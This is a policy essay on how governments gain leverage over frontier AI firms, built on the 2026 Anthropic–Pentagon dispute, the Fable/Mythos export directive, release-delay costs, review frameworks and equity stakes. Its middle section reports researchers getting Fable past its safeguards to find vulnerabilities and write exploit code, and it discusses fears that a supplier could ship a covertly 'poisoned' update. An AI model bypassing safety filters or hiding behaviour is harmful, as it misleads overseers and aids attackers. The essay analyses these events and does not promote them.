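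A firm that limits a model to approved users for safety reasons can still gain leverage from the restriction. A government that wants access has to ask for it, and the firm can attach conditions without threatening anyone. This leverage lasts until a rival or an open-weight developer offers the same abilities with fewer restrictions.

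## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon already had Claude running on its networks, and Anthropic could not switch it off there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, but three days later he announced that he would drop it and move to another supplier. The availability of other suppliers explains his choice better than the short useful life of a copied model does, although both may have played a part.

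### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

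Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

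Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not add further limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He took this as a demand for a say in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

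Michael also complained about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

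Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to sell its services on his terms, without the restrictions. The Act's reach over AI models is doubtful. Lin's account of the meeting includes no demand for the weights.

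Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The designation and the removal order

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Lawfare observed that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat.

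The government still wanted Anthropic's help for a while. Hegseth said the company would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate during the phase-out.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September. Michael was still negotiating. In a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, he wrote that they were "very close here".

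Hegseth had used two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Not in force | In force, with a request for rehearing |

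### Who controlled Claude on government networks

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. The two officials said that the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in running it. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each request for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

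The government produced no evidence against this account. Its lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Anthropic therefore could not enforce its usage policy through the software. Judge Lin described the policy as a purely contractual limit. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. But the companies that ran the platforms had also agreed to the policy, so they would have risked a lawsuit by helping the Pentagon break it.

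Claude's training also imposed some limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The only such case Lin discusses involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem.

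After the lawsuits began, the government shifted its argument from the model already installed to later versions. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

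To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it can't patch Claude like ordinary software. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Lin thought this process answered the government's fear and left only its distrust of Anthropic, since the government had offered no reason to think the tests inadequate and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

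The fear has some basis. Nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, and tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Lawfare says the government is worried about undisclosed guardrails, which a company could add without meaning harm. But the Pentagon would have the same problem with any supplier whose values differed from its own.

The appeals court took the danger more seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In its September opinion, the majority accepted that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. The judges wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot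 Mutiny.

The majority therefore treated Anthropic's ability to build the next model, normally a firm's best protection, as part of the risk that justified excluding the company.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" but refused to suspend the other designation. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

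Lin's final ruling in August went heavily against the government. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over the terms of a contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act also undermined the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

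The appeals court applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the 2018 act covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. Hegseth acted only after the negotiations failed.

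Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's terms and being designated a threat.

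On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main argument is that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

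### How quickly rivals replaced Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement's terms are hard to judge from the court papers. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken a customer from Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction implies that any new supplier would have to accept "any lawful use".

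Signing a new supplier takes less time than replacing the old one, though civilian agencies could at least turn Claude off quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The health department told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests it had none ready. Judge Lin mentions one contractor that moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

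The military gave itself much longer, up to 180 days, to remove Claude, even though Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors. The work may have involved retesting systems, approving new models for classified networks and rewriting contractors' software.

Lin's March injunction then complicated the timetable. Government lawyers argued in the San Francisco case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, but according to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. Lin's order gives no date by which another model had taken over Claude's military work. The dispute shows that the Pentagon could find another willing supplier almost at once, but not how soon or how well that supplier's model did the same job.

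The contract, worth at most $100 million a year on average, was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of doing business with Anthropic. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then.

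The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the department's assurances that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or even as a tool to write software for a Pentagon system. If Hegseth had said this in February, Anthropic's customers would have had much less reason to worry.

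### Whether Mythos improved Anthropic's position

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access, and later let government partners use the model. It also offered national security customers free help securing critical software.

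The government was interested in Mythos. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the designation under the 2018 act was still in force at the time.

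Mythos helped Anthropic in Lin's court. She asked why the government would work on such sensitive projects with a company it considered an intolerable security risk, and noted that the government had offered no explanation.

The new model helped Anthropic less in the dispute itself. On 3 June, after two months of talks between Anthropic and other parts of the government, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, and the appeals court upheld it in September. Lin's account does not mention any offer by the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's two restrictions in exchange for the model. Having a model the government wanted also did not protect the company from other kinds of pressure, since the Commerce Department's export directive led it to withdraw Mythos in June.

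Anthropic may not have tried to use Mythos as leverage. As far as the court record shows, it offered the model to the government without requiring an end to the designation. A government can be eager for a firm's next model and still concede nothing if the firm will supply it anyway.

### Why the Pentagon excluded Claude instead of seizing it

The Pentagon may have seen little value in a copy that Anthropic would not update. It already had Claude on its networks and could in practice have kept using it, but the model would have fallen behind within months. The majority's "trapped in amber" remark supports this explanation.

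The six-month removal period also fits the idea that model weights lose value quickly. With a half-life of two to seven months, a model keeps between an eighth and a little over half of its initial value after six months. By the deadline, the Pentagon would have been giving up a model that had already lost much of its advantage.

But there is no direct evidence that Hegseth or Michael reasoned this way. Hegseth said the six months were for a "seamless transition" to another service. The judges made their remark in September to answer Anthropic's point that it had no way to switch Claude off, not to explain why the Pentagon had decided against seizing anything. If Lin was right that the government's security concerns were a pretext, its arguments about future updates are even weaker evidence of its motives in February.

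Seizing a copy of the model would also have solved only part of the Pentagon's problem. The Pentagon had the model, but it lacked Anthropic's permission for two uses and a supplier it trusted to provide the next version. An order under the Defense Production Act might have overridden the usage policy, if the courts allowed it, but it could not have made officials trust a new model from a company they had just forced to cooperate.

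There is more direct evidence that Hegseth acted because he had other suppliers. He told Amodei so before the deadline, and OpenAI made its deal within hours of the break. With an equally good model on sale elsewhere, a copy of the weights would have saved the Pentagon too little to justify a court case. The January instruction and Michael's email of 4 March also suggest that the quarrel was over terms of use, and that a suitable clause would have ended it.

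Some facts count against this explanation. The government later told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and she concluded that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have saved the company. If the department had had good substitutes, it might have needed less than six months to switch, and the NSA would have had less reason to adopt Mythos in April. Hegseth may have exaggerated how easily he could replace Claude, as buyers often do when they negotiate.

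The other suppliers probably mattered most. They also made Anthropic's updates less important, because a new model from OpenAI can keep the Pentagon up to date just as a new Claude would. If Anthropic had been the only company at the frontier, the Pentagon would have had to choose between an ageing copy and a supplier that restricted how it used the model. The dispute does not show which it would have chosen. Mythos came closest to creating that situation, but the government had little to gain by seizing it because Anthropic was offering access.

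Neither explanation accounts for the order barring every military contractor from any business with Anthropic, which did not get the Pentagon a model or updates. Hegseth could have let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, although the appeals court found that the separate exclusion it reviewed was not a punishment for speech.

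An example like this could help a government that buys from several firms, because the others can see what might happen to them if they refuse. The Pentagon had already published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic left the Pentagon with a "conflicted strategy". Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Suppliers who fear this may accept the Pentagon's terms more readily, but they may also hesitate to put their best models on its networks.

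## What can a government do instead of taking the weights?

A government can delay the release of a firm's new models or arrange to get each one as it comes out. Either approach gives it some influence over the firm's later models, which a copy of the weights does not. The American government tried delay in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. It has since arranged to see new models early and to help decide who else gets them. Foreign governments have little of this influence and can lose access overnight.

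### Why a short delay is expensive

Frontier models lose value quickly, so a copy is less worth taking, but a delayed release does more damage to the firm. A new model earns the most in its first months, while it is better than what rivals sell. If officials delay its release and rivals keep to their own schedules, the model falls behind before it has earned anything.

The half-life formula for copied weights also gives the cost of a delay. A model that goes on sale m months late, with a half-life of h months, forfeits this share of its lifetime earnings:

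1 − 0.5^(m/h)

If a model's value halves every six months, a one-month delay costs about 11 per cent of that value and a three-month delay about 29 per cent. For a model that would have earned $5 billion, the one-month delay costs about $550 million. If the value halves every three months, the same delays cost 21 and 50 per cent.

The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the firm can keep selling its previous model and its researchers may be able to use the new one to help build the next. But customers who switch to a rival during the delay may not come back.

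A delay costs a firm much less if its rivals are delayed too. If all frontier models came out a month late, each firm would face the same competition and earn the same money a month later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, it would lose less than 1 per cent. But no government can delay everyone, and American officials have no authority over the Chinese firms that publish open-weight models. If a model loses value equally to rivals that are delayed and rivals that aren't, a one-month delay costs the firm about 6 per cent.

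All of this costs the government very little, because it needs no chips or engineers and probably owes no compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The government can also repeat the threat with every new model. A firm that cannot release its model loses sales to every customer, not only to the government it refused to supply.

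The policy analyst Dean Ball made a version of this argument in June 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison. Ball warned that every week of delay uses up part of the short period in which a firm can recover its training costs. With a six-month half-life, a week's delay costs nearly 3 per cent of a model's lifetime earnings. Ball also pointed out that companies are building data centres because they expect to sell AI services worldwide. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government might allow.

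If Ball is right, repeated delays would eventually hurt the government too. Investors would pay for less computing power, and the models the government wants to buy would improve more slowly. A single short delay is unlikely to have that effect, so officials may be tempted to treat each one as harmless.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, could use it.

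At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

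Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department did not give details of its concern in the letter, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

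Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison is fairly simple to check. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could do the same things with other models.

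The company also warned that applying such a strict standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a clear and fair process for using that power.

#### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent chip companies such letters about specific customers in China, but this one was unprecedentedly broad. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

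The order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and that the department never explained which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, serving a foreigner inside the United States can be an export only if the company releases controlled technology to that person. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

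The department's rules on releases to foreigners inside the country leave out compiled software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. This weakens a reply the department could make, that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train its own model. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release, so American export law suits a transfer of the file much better than ordinary access to the model.

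On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court, a week before the government lifted it. Even a strong legal case is of limited use to an AI firm in this position, because a court may take months to decide while the firm loses money every week.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. Fable stayed off the market, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

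Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos, while the company discussed access for its other partners with the government.

Lutnick's decision relied on promises from Anthropic, which Baran (2026) lists in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

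Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company offered agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help them run tests.

Fable had been on sale for three days when the order arrived. With a half-life of six months, being off sale for 18 days at that point costs a model about 7 per cent of its lifetime earnings, and with a half-life of three months about 13 per cent. Anthropic probably lost less than this, since some customers must have used its older models instead. DW reported that the government had also asked its rival OpenAI to limit the new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

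With a few letters, the government obtained commitments about models that Anthropic had not yet built. Taking a copy of Fable could not have secured those commitments. It is hard to know how much the order achieved, because Anthropic had been testing models with federal agencies for nearly two years and might have promised much the same without it.

Just Security notes speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI is evidence against this, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. The published commitments also don't cover Anthropic's two restrictions on military use, so the government does not seem to have used the delay to win that dispute.

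### Who controls new releases now

The framework for reviewing new models comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system and does not authorise a compulsory licence. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose them.

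The length of the review had been disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The formula shows why firms cared so much about the number of days. The table gives the share of lifetime earnings a firm would lose if the whole review delayed its release and rivals kept to their schedules.

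| Length of review | Loss with a 3-month half-life | Loss with a 6-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (sought by some in industry) | 10% | 5% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 20% | 11% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 50% | 29% |

A firm that does its own final tests during the same weeks would lose less. But the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so ordinary customers may wait longer.

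The system soon looked less voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a July CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House insisted that firms took part by choice, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Firms knew what had happened to Fable a month earlier, so they had some reason to comply even with a polite request.

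The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. *The Many Open Questions* calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but they would not justify keeping the rules secret.

Keeping the rules secret probably helps the largest firms, because a developer that has not seen the rules cannot plan a release around them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules.

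*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House's planned review would not apply to cheaper open models. The exemption would spare small developers the expense, but it would make delays more harmful to large firms, because open models can keep improving while officials examine a closed one.

#### The September accord

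On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

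Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* identifies four layers of oversight in the accord, with both internal and external audits. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

These commitments cover how companies supervise themselves, so they do not give the government any models. They could still improve its bargaining position if officials can see the auditors' findings, because a government that knows what a firm is about to release can decide earlier whether to buy, restrict or prepare for it.

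### Securing each new model as it comes out

A government that mainly wants to use frontier models needs a steady supply of them. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), also from June, directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from multiple vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also calls for secure computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts, both of which a government running copied weights would have to find for itself.

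In a passage quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Pentagon had recently given itself 180 days to remove Claude. It could have switched much faster with a second supplier already approved and running on the same networks. But a government that keeps a second supplier ready has to test, secure and pay for at least two models when it might need only one.

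The government can also set deadlines for its own agencies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can adopt new models quickly. Hegseth had already set the Pentagon a goal of using the latest models within 30 days of public release in his January memorandum, which also contained the "any lawful use" demand.

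If a model's value halves every six months, a government that buys each new model a month late still has about 89 per cent of the value of the best one. A government that instead took a copy of the weights only every six months would pay no fee, but each copy would lose half its value before the next one replaced it.

But a deadline leaves testers less time. Government lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that a supplier might hide something harmful in a new version. A government with that worry has a reason to test updates slowly, but it also has a reason to install them at once because older weights lose value quickly. Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

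Early access under the June order gets the government a model even sooner, but its main purpose is to find dangers before release, and firms can limit how officials use the model during the review. An agency that wants to use the model in its own operations still has to agree a supply contract with the firm.

#### The rights Microsoft has to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has already negotiated the kind of access that a government might want. Under an agreement with OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company. It also had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and so to models that OpenAI had not yet trained.

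Under a separate term of the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work). So a buyer can get models for many years without learning how to make them, as long as the supplier keeps delivering.

OpenAI had good reasons to keep delivering. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it and supplied much of its computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Each company would have lost a great deal by breaking with the other, and that makes an agreement self-enforcing.

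A government could offer an AI firm comparable benefits, such as large contracts, land, energy or help with obtaining chips. The firm might trust it less than it would trust another company, because a government can change the law after signing. For example, it could impose export controls on the firm, a risk OpenAI did not face from Microsoft.

### Whether owning shares would help

A share in an AI firm is a claim on the profits from all its future models, so it does not become obsolete when the current model does. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion in July, which would make a 5 per cent stake worth about $50 billion. That is 250 times the illustrative $200 million licence for a single copied model.

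Senior American officials discussed taking such stakes before the export directive, according to a report by the news site Semafor, summarised in Harvey (2026), *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put the shares into "Trump Accounts", the administration's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. The officials had made no decision by mid-June, and Microsoft and Meta showed little enthusiasm.

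Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would claim 50 per cent of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to the public each year (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company.

Owning shares in an AI firm would not by itself give the Pentagon a model. A small non-voting stake brings in money, but even a larger stake gives no right to use the company's products. Kalash suggests that governments which support AI firms should also negotiate access rights, guarantees that critical public services will keep running, and escrow, in which a third party holds important material and releases it if the company fails. If the escrow included weights, the firm would have to deposit each new version,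 because a year-old copy would have lost most of its advantage.

Owning shares would also give the government a share of the firm's losses from a delay. When a one-month delay costs a firm $550 million, a government with 5 per cent of the shares bears about $27 million of that, and one with half the shares bears $275 million. A government with a large stake would be more reluctant to hold up a release, and might also be more reluctant to enforce a safety rule.

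### The soft nationalisation thesis

Some writers on AI policy expect the American government to gain control of frontier AI through a series of measures, without owning the firms outright. They call this soft nationalisation. The government could inspect firms, limit their customers, require licences for large training runs, and place representatives on company boards. Officials would start with mild measures and add stronger ones as their security concerns grew.

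On this view, a full takeover is a last resort. It would meet enormous legal and political resistance, and it might destroy the competition that has kept American firms ahead. Officials would also have little need for it if they could get most of what they wanted in other ways. Kalash counts export controls, equity stakes, security vetoes and dependence on government contracts as forms of nationalisation, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun.

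Some events of 2026 fit the thesis well. Within about two months, and without acquiring any AI company, the government arranged to examine new models before their release, had two of them withdrawn, and reportedly began approving the customers for others.

Officials also backed down. The White House cut the planned review from 90 days to 30, the Commerce Department dropped its controls on Fable and Mythos after 18 days, and the September accord mostly left companies to supervise themselves. This looks more like bargaining, in which each side sometimes gives way, than a steady increase in control.

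The word "nationalisation" may also be too strong. Aircraft makers cannot sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, but few people would say the state has nationalised them. If every serious form of regulation counts as nationalisation, the thesis is almost certain to come true, and we learn little from it about who will make the important decisions.

Kalash objects that a government that owns shares in an AI firm may be reluctant to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break up its monopoly. Kalash therefore proposes keeping any shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and limiting or suspending the shares' voting rights. This would reduce the conflict of interest but also remove most of the influence a government might have hoped to gain from the shares.

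### Foreign buyers

Foreign governments have the most to fear from sudden restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable and Mythos in June without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, a group that covers all other countries, which are dependent to varying degrees.

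They do not think the danger is immediate, because most successful attacks on computer networks still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software. But the best models are becoming more useful to both attackers and defenders, so losing access to them will matter more each year.

Building a national frontier model is not a realistic answer for most of these countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. They recommend a mixture of cheaper measures:

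- negotiated guarantees of access to frontier models
- the ability to run models on machines at home
- open-weight models as a fallback
- computing and other resources shared with neighbouring countries
- training for specialists, and better basic security

A guarantee from Anthropic would not have been enough in June, because the company had to obey the Commerce Department whatever its contracts said. So the promise has to come from the American government. It might include a period of notice, or let hospitals and power companies keep using a model while officials investigate a problem. In his letters, Lutnick instead kept the right to change the terms at any time.

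Even a formal agreement between governments would be only as strong as the consequences of breaking it. A country that supplies something the United States needs could threaten to withhold it if the United States broke the agreement. A small ally with nothing to withhold would depend on American goodwill. A promise of 30 days' notice might still be useful, because it would give the ally time to move its most important systems to another model.

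An ally can better protect itself from an abrupt cut-off by persuading a firm to install the weights in a data centre on the ally's territory. Nobody could then switch the model off from America, just as Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's networks. The ally would still need permission to receive the next version. If Washington controlled the export of the model, the ally would probably need an American licence for the first version too, because sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering questions over the internet.

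A free model on local machines is the cheapest fallback. If it is six months behind the best model and a model's value halves every six months, as assumed earlier, it is worth half as much as the best model. In an 18-day interruption, an ally that has already tested the fallback loses the equivalent of nine days' use of the best model. If the ally never regains access, it permanently loses half the value.

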